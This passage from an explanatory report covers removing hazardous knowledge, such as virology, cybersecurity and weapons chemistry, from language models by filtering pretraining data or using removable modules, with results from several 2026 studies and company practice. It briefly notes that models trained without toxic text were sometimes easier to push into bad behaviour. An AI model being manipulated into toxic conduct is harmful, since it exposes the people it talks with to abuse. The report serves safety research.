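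This method works better than filtering when some labels are missing. Once the reserved parameters specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to update them too. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, all of which a filter using the same labels would have let through. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text.

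In the Wikipedia experiment, the model lost about as much general performance as it would have from training with 5% less computation. In medicine, chemistry and environmental subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model, which was trained on none of those articles, but worse than the model trained on everything except biology.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, gives a model separate small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of computer code. A company can switch each of the four modules on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Filtering would require a separate run for each version.

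To compare methods, Roland and colleagues ask how early in its training an ordinary model would have predicted a given kind of text equally well:

compute ratio = training steps the ordinary model needs to match the result / its total training steps

A ratio of 1 means no loss, and a lower ratio on a removed subject means better removal. When half the training data was unlabeled, their 800-million-parameter model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. With complete labels, the two methods performed about equally.

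A model that scores 0.60 still knows some virology. Part of that score reflects general language ability, which helps to predict text on any subject. Removal became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, and they don't know whether the separation between modules would survive later training such as RLHF.

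### Errors, inference and the loss to defenders

A filter can miss dangerous documents or remove harmless ones, and reducing one error usually increases the other. On test documents, the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The blocked terms included "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which often appear in ordinary medical writing. If the 44% figure held for the pretraining data, the strong filter would have discarded nearly 5% of all documents by mistake.

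Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents keeps more of the harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology. A model trained on unfiltered data could predict medical text equally well with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computation to match the filtered one.

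A few missed passages may still teach a model something. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents. A capable model might also work out a missing fact from harmless ones, for example by applying general biology to a dangerous case. Casper and colleagues treat whether models can do this as an open question. Both Rathi and Radford and Roland and colleagues found that filtering became more effective with scale, but their models were far smaller than today's leading ones. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien, who was lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, predicts that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but won't hold up as models improve.

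Filtering also seems better suited to removing knowledge than to preventing behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small share of documents. A model needs no precise facts to be toxic, and models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds filtering more effective for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours. Filtering would therefore be a poor remedy for flattery, which requires very little knowledge.

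Removing a subject from a model also takes it away from people who need it for protection. The virology that could help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines, and in cybersecurity, attack and defence rely on such similar knowledge that Casper and colleagues doubt whether filtering can separate them. Removable modules partly solve this problem for closed models, because a company can leave them on for vetted users. With an open-weight model, attackers can also use any module the developer publishes.

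### Use by AI companies

Companies have begun to filter pretraining data for safety. In documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI says it filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which this filtering was ineffective, unlike the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Developers seldom disclose how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

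Filtering pretraining data had a modest effect in an experiment at Anthropic. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* reports that accuracy on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons fell from 33.7% to about 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's lead over random guessing. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and code stayed about the same.

In 2026, Meta credited its Muse Spark model's firm refusal of requests about biological and chemical weapons to a combination of pretraining filters, safety training and outside safeguards. How much the filters contributed is unclear, and refusal rates can't measure it, because a model can refuse to discuss something it knows well.

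*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, reports that developers of open models trained on DNA and protein sequences, such as Evo 2, also rely on data filtering. Casper and colleagues cite research by Wei's group as evidence that filtering out niche scientific topics doesn't provide lasting protection.

Stella Biderman, who proposed the *Deep Ignorance* project, told Fortune that the large AI companies have the resources to filter their data this way but reveal little about their pretraining, so it is unclear whether they do.
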